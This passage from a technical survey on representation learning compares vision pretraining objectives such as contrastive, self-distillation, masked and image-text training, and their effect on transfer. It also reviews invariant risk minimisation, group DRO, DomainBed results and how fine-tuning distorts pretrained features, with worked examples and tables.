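The theory behind STAMP assumes that P(y | x) does not change and that the shift is bounded. Because the score describes the outputs of an existing head, it can't predict how well the backbone would work on a task with new labels.

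### Do these measures cause transfer?

None of these studies shows that changing the measured quantity alone changes transfer. Masarczyk and colleagues found that rank and OOD probe accuracy fall together from layer to layer, but many other properties of the features also change with depth. Harun and colleagues trained matched networks with and without augmentation, which shows that augmentation caused the improvement in transfer. However, augmentation changes much more than the rank, and they did not vary the rank on its own.

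Chou and colleagues leave causal tests to future work. They note that untrained networks have a very high effective dimension but poor features, so a high dimension alone is not enough for good transfer. Their measures apply only to trained networks with similar in-distribution accuracy.

Some of these measures can even change without changing what a probe can do. Suppose a backbone has two uncorrelated features with variances of 1 and 0.01 within each class. The participation ratio is 1.02. Multiplying the second feature by 10 raises the ratio to 2, its maximum for two features, but rescaling does not affect the predictions of an unpenalised probe, as explained earlier. A regulariser that raised the participation ratio only in this way would therefore add no information.

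The experiments closest to a causal test are those from the previous section that used the training loss to control class separation or collapse. Transfer usually changed too, but it barely changed in the small vision transformer. A direct test would train networks with several regularisers that all raise the effective dimension by the same amount, and check whether transfer improves equally with each.

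## Which pretraining objectives produce features that transfer to new tasks?

Most networks in the last two sections learned from class labels, and the losses that grouped each class most tightly led to the worst probe performance on new tasks. Many current backbones learn from other signals, such as captions or the images themselves. A pretraining objective determines which differences between images a network has to represent to reduce its loss. Objectives are hard to compare because developers often change the data, architecture and length of training at the same time. The most useful experiments therefore hold at least the data and architecture fixed.

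### What each objective rewards

Consider again the network that sees long-haired and short-haired dogs and cats. Species is the pretraining label, and hair length is the later task.

Supervised cross-entropy depends only on the scores for "dog" and "cat". Hair length does not help distinguish them, so the loss does not encourage the network to represent it. The network may still represent hair length to some extent, because it recognises animals partly by their fur.

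Supervised contrastive training (SupCon) uses the same labels but compares the images in a batch with one another. Let zᵢ be the network's output for image i, scaled to length 1, and let P(i) be the set of other images in the batch with the same label. The loss for image i is

Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p∈P(i)} log [ exp(zᵢ·z_p/τ) / Σ_{a≠i} exp(zᵢ·z_a/τ) ],

where τ is a temperature, as in cosine softmax. The loss falls when images of the same class move together and other images move away. It therefore penalises any difference between the outputs for long-haired and short-haired dogs.

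Self-supervised contrastive training needs no labels. The network processes two random alterations of each image, called views, which typically differ in cropping, orientation and colour. If zᵢ and z′ᵢ are its outputs for the two views of image i in a batch of N images, the usual loss, InfoNCE, is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(zᵢ·z′ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·z′ⱼ/τ) ].

This is cross-entropy for a task in which every image is its own class. Suppose N is 256, τ is 0.1 and the two views of an image have a similarity of 0.9. The correct match gets a probability of 97% if every other image has a similarity of 0 to the first view, but 18% if the others have a similarity of 0.5. The network therefore has to represent whatever distinguishes one dog from another, which can include hair length, and ignore whatever the alterations change. *Diverse Imagenet Models Transfer Better* (Nayman, Golbert and colleagues, 2022)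 cites a comparison in which self-supervised features seemed to discard colour.

Image-text contrastive training, the method behind CLIP, replaces the second view with the image's caption, which a separate text network processes. The symmetric form of InfoNCE averages the losses for matching images to captions and captions to images. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) uses this form to align frozen text features with frozen image features. Hair length affects the loss only if captions mention it or something related, such as the breed. SigLIP, a variant, instead classifies each image-caption pair as matching or not.

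Self-distillation, the method behind the DINO family, trains a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" whose weights are a running average of the student's. For each image crop, each network outputs probabilities over many learned categories, called prototypes. The loss is −Σₖ tₖ log sₖ, where tₖ and sₖ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for prototype k on different crops of the same image. This loss does not push different images apart, so a network could reach a low loss by giving every image the same probabilities. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a step that prevents this by balancing the teacher's assignments across prototypes. DINOv3 has about 256,000 prototypes for whole images, so the training signal can be much finer than ImageNet's thousand labels.

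Masked prediction hides part of an image and trains the network to fill it in. A masked autoencoder (MAE) predicts the missing pixels. To predict the pixels of a dog's coat, it needs to represent lighting and background as well as fur. The objective doesn't directly train it to arrange these features so that a linear classifier can separate kinds of animal. Other versions predict a teacher network's output for the hidden patches instead of their pixels. DINOv3 combines this objective with self-distillation and a small term that spreads the features of a batch apart, similar to the nearest-neighbour term that Harun and colleagues used to prevent collapse.

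### The projection head

Contrastive training and self-distillation usually apply the loss to the output of a projection head, a small network on top of the backbone that developers discard after pretraining. DINOv3's image-level head reduces 4,096 features to 512 numbers before comparing them with the prototypes.

The projection head lets the network discard information for the loss while keeping it in the backbone. Suppose a backbone outputs one feature for shape and one for colour, and two views of a flower give (1, 1) and (1, −1) because their colours differ. The cosine similarity of these vectors is 0, so without a head the views would count as unrelated under InfoNCE, and the backbone could raise their similarity only by suppressing colour. If a head passes on only the shape feature, its outputs for the two views are identical, and a probe can still read colour from the backbone.

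Harun and colleagues designed networks with separate layers for transfer and detection, and probes on the encoder also transferred much better than probes on the projector above it. Those networks learned from class labels, so the results don't test contrastive learning. But they suggest that the projection head acts like the tunnel in an ordinary classifier, with the advantage that a developer can remove it.

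A projection head does not guarantee that the backbone keeps useful information. Keeping colour information that the head discards does not lower the loss, and the evidence on self-supervised features suggests that the backbone loses some of it.

### Objectives compared on ImageNet

Nayman and colleagues compared ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. The self-supervised methods were DINO, SwAV, and two contrastive methods, SimCLR and MoCo-v2. SwAV trains a network to assign two views of an image to the same learned cluster. They fitted linear probes on 14 other datasets.

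They also fine-tuned each self-supervised network on ImageNet labels, updating the backbone once for every T updates of the head. T = 1 is ordinary fine-tuning, and with larger values the backbone changes more slowly. They call this controlled label injection.

The table gives a transfer score for each network. The score is the network's log odds of a correct answer on each dataset minus the average for all the networks compared, averaged over datasets and multiplied by 100. A network that leads another by 10 points has about 1.11 times the odds of a correct answer.

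| Pretraining on ImageNet | No label injection | T = 1 | T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised cross-entropy | 7.3 | – | – |
| SupCon | 12.6 | – | – |
| DINO | 8.1 | 13.1 | 22.6 |
| SwAV | 0.3 | 8.9 | 18.1 |
| MoCo-v2 | −31.1 | −12.4 | −11.8 |
| SimCLR | −48.0 | 8.9 | −1.5 |

SupCon did better than ordinary cross-entropy, even though its loss pulls images of the same class together. Its projection head may be part of the reason. Among the self-supervised methods, DINO roughly matched the supervised network, and SimCLR was far behind.

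SwAV's results on individual datasets are more useful than its average. It beat the supervised network on nine of the 14 datasets, including Cars (71.0% against 67.4%) and Flowers (90.6% against 86.5%). It trailed most on Dogs (76.4% against 90.4%) and Pets (88.9% against 93.0%), whose breeds overlap heavily with ImageNet's classes. Without those two datasets, SwAV would lead by about 5 points on average. This agrees with Kornblith and colleagues' finding that tight classes help when a new task shares classes with the old one.

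After full fine-tuning on the target tasks, the supervised, SupCon, SwAV and DINO networks had nearly equal scores.

These comparisons use the same images and architecture, but the training recipes differ in other ways. SwAV and DINO are usually trained on more crops of each image than SimCLR is, so the loss function may not explain all of their lead.

### Feature diversity

Nayman and colleagues propose that features transfer better when they are diverse. They measure diversity from the network's weights, without using images. In the first version, each column of a layer's weight matrix counts as one feature, and an algorithm merges groups of columns while the average cosine similarity between two groups exceeds a threshold. The layer's diversity is the number of remaining groups divided by the number of columns. They average this ratio over layers and over a range of thresholds. The second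 version measures how many principal directions are needed to account for the columns' variance.

Multiplying diversity by ImageNet accuracy gives a "calibrated" score. Across 40 models, the rank correlation between this score and probe transfer was 0.89 with the first measure of diversity and 0.91 with the second. The reported relationship was much weaker for ImageNet accuracy alone. Diversity alone would not be enough, since untrained networks can have it too.

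SwAV and DINO features were highly diverse, while SimCLR and MoCo-v2 features were relatively undiverse, so training a network to tell individual images apart does not ensure diverse features. Training with labels does not rule out diverse features, since a supervised network trained for 600 epochs had more diverse features than one trained for 200.

The 40 models are not independent tests, because some were made from the same self-supervised starting points with different values of T. Nayman and colleagues note that both measures, like the participation ratio, can rise without the features becoming more useful. For example, a filter with almost no effect can point in a new direction and count as an extra feature. They therefore do not expect a training term that directly rewards diversity to work well.

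### Three objectives on two billion web images

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, made a similar comparison at a much larger scale. They trained vision transformers with 1 to 7 billion parameters on the same two billion web images, using either DINOv2's objective, which combines self-distillation with masked prediction, or image-text contrastive training (CLIP). They also trained MAE models of up to 5 billion parameters. Only CLIP used the images' captions.

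Their main test was answering questions about images. They froze each backbone, connected it to a language model through a small adapter, and fine-tuned the adapter and the language model. This resembles a non-linear probe more than a linear one. The table gives the average score over 16 benchmarks and the scores for two of the four categories in that average. "Text and charts" covers reading and diagrams, and "visual detail" covers questions that depend closely on the image.

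| Objective | All, 1 billion parameters | All, 5 billion parameters | Text and charts, 5 billion | Visual detail, 5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 49.0 | 52.8 | 30.2 | 59.8 |
| MAE | 49.2 | 51.5 | 32.7 | 56.6 |
| CLIP | 52.3 | 52.5 | 34.9 | 54.8 |

CLIP was ahead at the smaller size but barely improved as it grew. At 5 billion parameters, the DINOv2 and CLIP averages differed by only 0.3 points, which could be noise. The models differed more within individual categories. CLIP was best at text and charts, DINOv2 was best at visual detail, and MAE read text better than DINOv2. The best objective for transfer therefore depends on the target task, even when the training images are the same.

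Changing the images had a larger effect than changing the objective. Fan and colleagues kept only the 1.3% of images that contained charts, tables or documents and trained a 2-billion-parameter network on them with the DINOv2 objective. Its score for text and charts rose from 26.8 to 40.4. CLIP trained on all the images scored 36.1. They did not report CLIP on the filtered images, so we can't tell whether CLIP would have gained as much. When they trained DINOv2 networks on ImageNet instead of the web images, the average score stayed near 46 at every size from 1 to 5 billion parameters.

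Fan and colleagues also tested linear probes on ImageNet, but there they compared their networks with CLIP-type models that others had trained. Their self-supervised 7-billion-parameter DINOv2 network reached 86.5%, and MetaCLIP, a strong open version of CLIP, reached 86.4%. The DINOv2 network's advantage was much clearer in segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel.

### Current backbones

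DINOv3 (2025) has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained without captions. The table compares linear probes on its features with linear probes on those of DINOv2, Web-DINO (the network from Fan and colleagues) and two image-text models, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. The ObjectNet column shows how a probe trained on ImageNet performs under a label-preserving shift. The last two columns give results for probes trained on new tasks.

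| Backbone | Training signal | ImageNet | ObjectNet | 12 small datasets | iNaturalist 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | images | 87.3 | 66.4 | 92.6 | 86.1 |
| Web-DINO | images | 85.9 | 69.7 | 90.2 | 74.1 |
| DINOv3 | images | 88.4 | 79.0 | 93.0 | 89.8 |
| SigLIP 2 | images and captions | 89.1 | 78.6 | 93.7 | 82.7 |
| Perception Encoder | images and captions | 89.3 | 80.2 | 94.5 | 87.0 |

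No training signal gives the best results on every test. DINOv3 scores highest on iNaturalist, which covers plant and animal species, while Perception Encoder scores highest on the other three tests. Besides their training signals, the models differ in size, data and amount of training. SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder learned from more than 40 billion image-caption pairs, while DINOv3's main dataset has about 1.7 billion images. DINOv3's training data also include ImageNet, which may help its ImageNet score.

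Web-DINO and DINOv3 have similar objectives and nearly the same number of parameters, yet they differ by 15.7 points on iNaturalist, more than twice the gap between DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. *DINOv3* shows how much of such a gap the data can cause, using networks trained with the same objective on four datasets for a fifth of the usual number of steps.

| Training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet | iNaturalist 2021 |
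|---|---|---|---|
| Uncurated web images | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 |
| Balanced by clustering | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 |
| Chosen for similarity to selected datasets | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 |
| DINOv3's mixture | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 |

Changing the pretraining data raised iNaturalist accuracy by 17 points but ImageNet accuracy by only 2.4. Selecting images that resemble known datasets also makes the pretraining data more similar to likely test tasks, so diversity does not explain all of the gain.

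Longer training can improve classification while making segmentation worse. During DINOv3's training, ImageNet probe accuracy kept rising, but segmentation got worse after about 200,000 steps. Its developers added a loss that keeps the similarities between patches of an image close to those in an earlier version of the network. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, showing the largest network 8 billion images instead of 2 billion raised its ImageNet accuracy from 86.0% to 86.5% but lowered its segmentation score with a linear classifier from 49.1 to 42.1. A developer who used ImageNet accuracy to decide when to stop training would not notice that the features were losing local detail.

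### Data or language as the source of robustness

CLIP models attracted attention because their accuracy fell much less than usual under label-preserving shifts. Typical ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNet-V2, while CLIP models lost about 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) argue in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that this robustness comes from the variety of the training images, rather than from captions teaching more robust features. They tested five possible causes by measuring effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds the level predicted by its accuracy on the original test set.

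Researchers collected the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet images, then trained a CLIP model and an ordinary classifier on the same images. Both kinds of model had roughly the same relationship between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift, and neither came close to the robustness of the original CLIP models. Starting training from the text network of an original CLIP model raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

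They then used YFCC-15M, a dataset of 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does give robust models. They trained a network with SimCLR on the images alone, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on 1.7 million images that they labelled by searching the captions for ImageNet class names. This model reached 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under distribution shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP. Its effective robustness was similar, although it had no language network and used the captions only as a source of labels.

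Three other causes also failed to explain the effect:

- Training on fewer images moves a model along the usual line but not off it, which counts against dataset size.
- Changing the text prompts that CLIP uses to name the classes raised effective robustness only by lowering accuracy. Mixing in random guesses has the same effect, as the earlier CIFAR-10.2 example showed.
- Contrastive and other self-supervised methods trained on ImageNet had little or no effective robustness, so the contrastive loss alone is not the cause.

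The matched models were much less accurate than the original CLIP models, and an effect of language might appear only at larger scale. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) leaves the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question. The later results support Fang and colleagues on one point, that a model can be highly robust without captions. DINOv3, which was trained without captions, reached 79.0% accuracy on ObjectNet, against 78.6% for SigLIP 2. The two models learned from different images, so this comparison doesn't rule out a contribution from captions.

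Fang and colleagues drew their conclusion from shifts that keep the same labels. The objective can still matter for new tasks, since SimCLR and DINO transferred very differently after learning from the same ImageNet images. Direct evidence that training with language helps is weak for new tasks too. Fang and colleagues cite a study by Devillers and colleagues that found no consistent advantage for models trained on images and text in linear probes or few-shot tests.

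### When features from a mixture are good enough

Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025) show in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For* that supervised pretraining on a broad mixture of data can still leave a network without good features for some parts of that mixture.

Let the pretraining distribution be P_mix = Σⱼ λⱼPⱼ, where the weights λⱼ are positive and sum to 1, and suppose a user cares about one component, Pᵢ. The user can train a backbone and head directly on unlimited data from Pᵢ, or train a backbone φ_mix on P_mix, freeze it and fit a linear head γ on Pᵢ. The second model can match the first if, for some γ, γᵀφ_mix(x) predicts as well on Pᵢ as the first model does.

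If the pretrained classifier makes no errors on the mixture, it also makes none on any component Pᵢ, because every component has positive weight. Its old head therefore already works on Pᵢ. Yang and colleagues argue that networks trained on broad mixtures rarely reach zero error. They assume that some errors remain and that training has a sparsity bias, meaning it keeps only features that help reduce the pretraining loss.

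They first prove that a feature correlated with the label in one component is also correlated with it in almost every mixture. Their proof adds the covariances within components but leaves out the differences between component means. The result still holds, because the covariance in the mixture is a quadratic function of the weights that is not zero everywhere. A network may still not learn the feature, as their example with two features and four components shows. The table gives the probability of each point. The weights in the last column, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, are chosen here for illustration.

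| (φ₁, φ₂) | Label | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ | P₄ | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | + | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| (−1, 0) | + | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| (0, 1) | − | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0, −1) | − | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A linear head can classify each component perfectly with one feature, φ₁ for P₁ and P₂, and φ₂ for P₃ and P₄. No line separates all four points of the mixture. The best linear classifier misclassifies the point with the least weight, (−1, 0), and predicts "+" when φ₁ is above 0.5. Its accuracy is 80%, and it does not use φ₂. If the backbone keeps only φ₁, a new head can reach 100% on P₁ and P₂. On P₃ and P₄ it can reach only 75%, because φ₁ is 0 for the negative points and either −1 or 1 for the positive ones. A network trained directly on P₃ would reach 100%.

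A contrastive objective without labels would favour keeping φ₂ here, because the two negative points have the same value of φ₁ and a network without φ₂ could not distinguish them.

The example works only if classifiers must be linear in these two features. A deep network could compute φ₁², which is 1 for both positive points and 0 for both negative ones, and so make no errors on the mixture. Yang and colleagues rule this out by assumption, arguing that fine-tuning changes the weights little and so amounts to fitting a linear head on a fixed, larger set of features. The example proves that pretraining on a mixture can lose necessary features, but not that it usually does. All four components also use the same labelling rule, so the theory applies to new tasks only by analogy.

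Yang and colleagues also tested ensembles. They trained several ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet from different random seeds, joined their feature vectors and fitted one probe. Total training time was about the same in each row.

| Networks | Steps per network | ImageNet | iNaturalist 2018 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450,000 | 78.4 | 33.7 | 71.0 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 78.5 | 40.4 | 74.2 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 78.3 | 42.9 | 76.8 |
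| 5 | 80,000 | 77.8 | 46.2 | 77.1 |

A probe on five networks raised iNaturalist accuracy by 12.5 points but hardly changed ImageNet accuracy. Yang and colleagues conclude that each network learns a different subset of the useful features. The gain could also come from the probe having five times as many features to combine, or from stopping training early, which Galanti and colleagues found often improves transfer. A probe on a single network trained for 80,000 steps would help separate these explanations. Once deployed, the ensemble needs five times as much computation per image as a single network.

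### Choosing an objective

A large self-distilled or image-text model trained on varied images is a good starting point for a frozen backbone with a linear head. The results above don't support a general preference for either. The overlap between the target task and the pretraining data is a better guide. For example, an ImageNet classifier is a strong choice for identifying dog breeds, and an image-text model is a strong choice for tasks that involve reading. A model trained only to reconstruct pixels is a riskier choice for a linear head, though it may do well after fine-tuning.

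Published rankings can also fail on an unusual task. Hackett, Thudumu and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC*, compared four vision transformers of the same size on grading emeralds by their visible flaws. Logistic regression on frozen features gave these AUROC values, averaged over the three grades:

| Pretraining | Logistic regression |
|---|---|
| Supervised on ImageNet | 0.768 |
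| SigLIP 2 | 0.735 |
| MAE | 0.636 |
| DINOv3 | 0.625 |

The dataset had only 37 stones, and the four models were trained on different images, so the results are weak evidence about pretraining objectives. Always choosing the most common grade would be correct for 21 stones (56.8%). The supervised model graded 22 correctly (59.5%), and the other three graded fewer than 21 correctly.

MAE features reached an AUROC of 0.713 with a non-linear classifier, but random numbers in their place reached 0.689. A developer with so few labels cannot reliably choose between objectives, and collecting more labelled examples will probably help more than testing more backbones. With a few hundred labels, fitting a probe on each of several candidates takes little computation and measures transfer to the actual task.

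## Which training methods help when the task stays the same but the data shift?

Under a label-preserving shift, a developer can keep the existing classification head if the classifier's rule still works on the new inputs. Some training methods compare data from several sources to look for such a rule. Others start from a large pretrained network and aim to keep fine-tuning from damaging it.

### Invariant risk minimisation

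ERM pools the training data from every source. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that pooling discards useful evidence. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% of those from another, the difference shows that the link between cows and grass is unstable, but mixing the photographs hides that difference.

They call each source an environment. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which one head is the best possible head in every environment at once:

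minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘φ) over φ and w, subject to w minimising Rₑ(·∘φ) in every training environment e,

where Rₑ is the risk in environment e, φ the backbone and w the head.

In the example, the task is to predict a number Y from its cause X₁ and its effect X₂. X₁ is noise with variance σ², Y is X₁ plus more noise with variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise with variance 1. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20.

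The best linear predictor in one environment is (X₁ + σ²X₂)/(σ² + 1), so the weight on X₂ is 0.91 in one environment and 0.95 in the other. ERM on equal amounts of data from both gives X₂ a weight of 0.94, with a mean squared error of about 0.94. Predicting Y from X₁ alone gives mean squared errors of 10 and 20, but the best coefficient is 1 in both environments. If something in deployment fixes X₂ at a million, the ERM prediction is wrong by about 940,000, while the error of the X₁ predictor doesn't change. A developer who uses IRM therefore gives up a lot of in-distribution accuracy for protection against changes that may never happen.

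The constraint contains a separate optimisation problem for each environment, which makes the whole problem highly non-convex and hard to solve, as *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) points out. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a simpler version, IRMv1. It fixes the head at w = 1, so that the predictor f is the whole network, and adds a penalty:

Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ · (dRₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ].

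The derivative is 0 if scaling the outputs would not reduce the error in environment e. For the ERM predictor it is 0.59 where σ² = 10 and −0.59 where σ² = 20, because the outputs are slightly too large in the first environment and too small in the second. For X₁ it is 0 in both. Of these two predictors, X₁ has the lower objective value once λ exceeds about 41.

With only one environment, the ERM solution already satisfies the constraint, so IRM changes nothing. With two environments, the only linear predictors in this example that satisfy the constraint are X₁ and the one that always outputs 0. Problems with more spurious features generally need more environments. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) cites a result that guarantees that IRMv1 finds the right classifier only if the environments outnumber the spurious features. Arjovsky and colleagues found that two environments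 were often enough in practice, but could not extend their theory to non-linear features. The environments must also differ, so splitting one dataset at random does not help, and splitting it by a badly chosen variable can create new spurious correlations.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest group error instead of the average:

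minimise max_g R_g(f) over f.

During training, it increases the weight of whichever groups currently have the largest errors.

The earlier classifier predicts the sign of x₁ + a·x₂. Suppose x₂ has its usual sign in 90% of the training examples and the opposite sign in the other 10%. With a = 0.5, accuracy is 91.0% in the large group and 67.3% in the small one, or 88.6% on average. With a = 0, it is 84.1% in both groups. Average accuracy is therefore higher with a = 0.5, but a = 0 gives the highest worst-group accuracy of any value of a.

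Group DRO, which minimises the largest error across groups, avoids a shortcut only when the shortcut fails in one of the groups. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, minimising the largest error amounts to ERM with some reweighting of the groups. In their cause-and-effect example, X₂ is useful in both environments, so no reweighting removes it. Group DRO gives X₂ a coefficient of 0.95, the best value for the noisier environment.

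Group DRO therefore needs labels for groups that include examples where the shortcut fails, usually defined by combining the class with the spurious attribute. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, tested it with such labels on six image datasets with planted or known shortcuts, such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds. Accuracy on the minority groups, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, averaged 71.3% across the datasets for ERM and 82.2% for group DRO. Giving small groups more weight reached 80.8%, and discarding examples from large groups reached 80.4%, so most of the gain came from balancing the data. Three methods that infer the groups from the training loss reached only 73.0% to 74.2%.

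### DomainBed

These gains disappear when the group labels give only the source of each image. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced the DomainBed test framework because earlier researchers had compared methods on different datasets, with different networks and different ways of choosing hyperparameters. Its first release had seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same classes. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one domain at a time, trained on the rest, tried 20 hyperparameter settings per method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

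They chose among the 20 settings by three rules:

- Training-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains with each training domain left out in turn and picks the setting with the best average accuracy on the domains left out.
- Test-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on some images from the test domain. A real developer would not have these, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat it only as a reference.

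The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the seven datasets.

| Method | What it adds to ERM | Training-domain | Leave-one-out | Test-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | nothing | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | the invariance penalty | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | more weight on domains with larger errors | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| Mixup | blends of images from different domains | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
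| MLDG | practice at adapting between domains | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| CORAL | similar feature means and covariances across domains | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | similar feature distributions across domains | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | features from which a second network cannot tell the domain | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| C-DANN | the same, within each class | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |

In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison, no method beat empirical risk minimisation (ERM) by more than one point under any model-selection rule. This is partly because they gave ERM a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning. On PACS, their ERM reached 85.7% accuracy, against 84.5% for the best earlier result they found from any method.

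IRM's one large gain over ERM was on Colored MNIST, the digit dataset with a reversed colour cue, where it reached 70.2% against 58.5% with test-domain validation. Over the other six datasets, IRM averaged about 69.0% and ERM 70.7%. With training-domain validation, all nine methods scored between 51.5% and 52.0% on Colored MNIST, although a classifier that used only the shape of the digit could reach about 75%. Selecting models by training-domain accuracy favours those that use the colour.

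Given this result, a developer who knows only which source each image came from has little reason to expect IRM or group DRO to beat well-tuned ERM. The result does not show that the two methods are useless, because few of these datasets penalise shortcuts and a domain label such as "sketch" does not mark the examples where a shortcut fails.

### DomainBed split by alignment with pretraining

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet for the five non-digit datasets in DomainBed. Later methods start from CLIP and score much higher. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) asked whether the higher scores came from better methods or only from better pretraining.

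For each test image, they computed an alignment score, which is the cosine similarity between CLIP's features for the image and its features for a text naming the correct class, such as "a photo of a dog". This score predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than the test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data did. They discarded images scoring below 0.15, which were often mislabelled, and those scoring above 0.4, which often contained the class name as text, and split the rest at 0.21. They trained each method on the full source data. The table gives each method's accuracy in per cent on each part of the test data, averaged over the five datasets.

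| Method | How it works | Aligned | Not aligned | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | classifies from text descriptions | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| CORAL | matches feature statistics across domains | 70.6 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| ERM | ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| LP-FT | trains a probe, then fine-tunes | 72.0 | 47.7 | 66.3 |
| SAGM | seeks weights where the loss is flat | 73.2 | 46.9 | 67.3 |
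| SWAD | averages weights over a chosen part of training | 78.6 | 51.1 | 72.2 |
| Attention tuning | changes only the attention layers | 78.4 | 51.8 | 72.7 |
| MPA | averages weights after an initial period | 79.8 | 53.0 | 73.6 |
| VL2V-SD | trains towards CLIP's image and text outputs | 81.6 | 53.7 | 74.9 |
| MIRO | keeps features close to CLIP's | 81.7 | 52.4 | 75.0 |
| MIRO + SWAD | combines the two | 83.6 | 55.3 | 77.0 |
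| MIRO + MPA | combines the two | 84.1 | 57.2 | 77.7 |
| CLIPood | averages weights with CLIP's and uses its text features | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| Reference model | also trains on the test domains | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

With CLIP as the starting point, several methods beat ERM by a wide margin, so the DomainBed result no longer holds in its original form. Each successful method limits how far the network moves from its pretrained weights or averages its weights. CORAL, the only method tested that is designed to find features common to the training domains, did slightly worse than ERM. On the full data, ordinary fine-tuning scored six points lower than no fine-tuning.

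Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit what the backbone learned in pretraining and learn few new features that generalise. The gap between CLIPood and the reference model is 6.3 points on aligned images and 18.7 on the rest, which supports their conclusion. But the unaligned images are also harder, since even the reference model scores 15 points lower on them. Fine-tuning with CLIPood also improved on plain CLIP by more on the unaligned images (9.0 points) than on the aligned ones (5.7 points), so the network did learn something useful from the source data about images that CLIP had handled badly.

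### How a random head distorts good features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain why ordinary fine-tuning can make a good backbone worse. They analyse a network with two linear layers and output vᵀBx, where the matrix B is the backbone and the vector v is the head. Training starts from a pretrained B and a random v, and the training inputs do not vary in all the directions that deployment inputs can.

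The gradient of the loss with respect to B is built from the training inputs, so each step changes B only along directions that occur in those inputs. Meanwhile the head adjusts to the changed part of B, but it also multiplies the unchanged part.

In a small invented example, the true output is y = x₁ + x₂, and the pretrained backbone computes one perfect feature, (x₁ + x₂)/√2, so its weights b₁ and b₂ both start at 0.71. Because x₂ is 0 in every training example, fine-tuning changes only b₁ and the head's weight v. With very small steps, the difference b₁² − v² stays constant. Training stops when v·b₁ = 1, which fits the training data perfectly. The table gives the results for three starting values of v, and the correct output is 1 for both test inputs.

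| Starting v | Final v | Final b₁ | Output for (1, 0), seen in training | Output for (0, 1), unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41, from a linear probe | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.88 | 1.13 | 1 | 0.62 |
| −1 | −1.13 | −0.88 | 1 | −0.80 |

A probe trained on the same data learns v = 1.41 and predicts correctly everywhere, because it keeps the two backbone weights in proportion. Fine-tuning from a poor head fits the training data equally well but gets the unseen direction wrong, reversing its sign in the last row.

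Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the out-of-distribution (OOD) error of fine-tuning that holds at every moment of training:

√L_ood ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w*‖) / (1 + ‖w*‖)² − ε ].

L_ood is the mean squared error on OOD inputs, and σ_min(Σ) is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ = E[xxᵀ] for those inputs. The number of features is k, w* is the vector of true weights on the inputs, and ε bounds the error of the pretrained features. The angle θ measures how far the features lie from the directions missing in training, and φ measures how wrong the starting head v₀ is compared with the ideal head v*, with φ² = |(v₀ᵀv*)² − (v*ᵀv*)²|. In the middle row of the table, where Σ is the identity matrix, the bound is 0.24 and the actual root mean squared error is 0.38.

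The bound is useful only when ε is small. If the pretrained features are poor, fine-tuning may be the better choice because it can improve them. Fine-tuning also usually does better on ID data because it can adapt the features to the task, which a probe cannot do.

### Probing first, then fine-tuning

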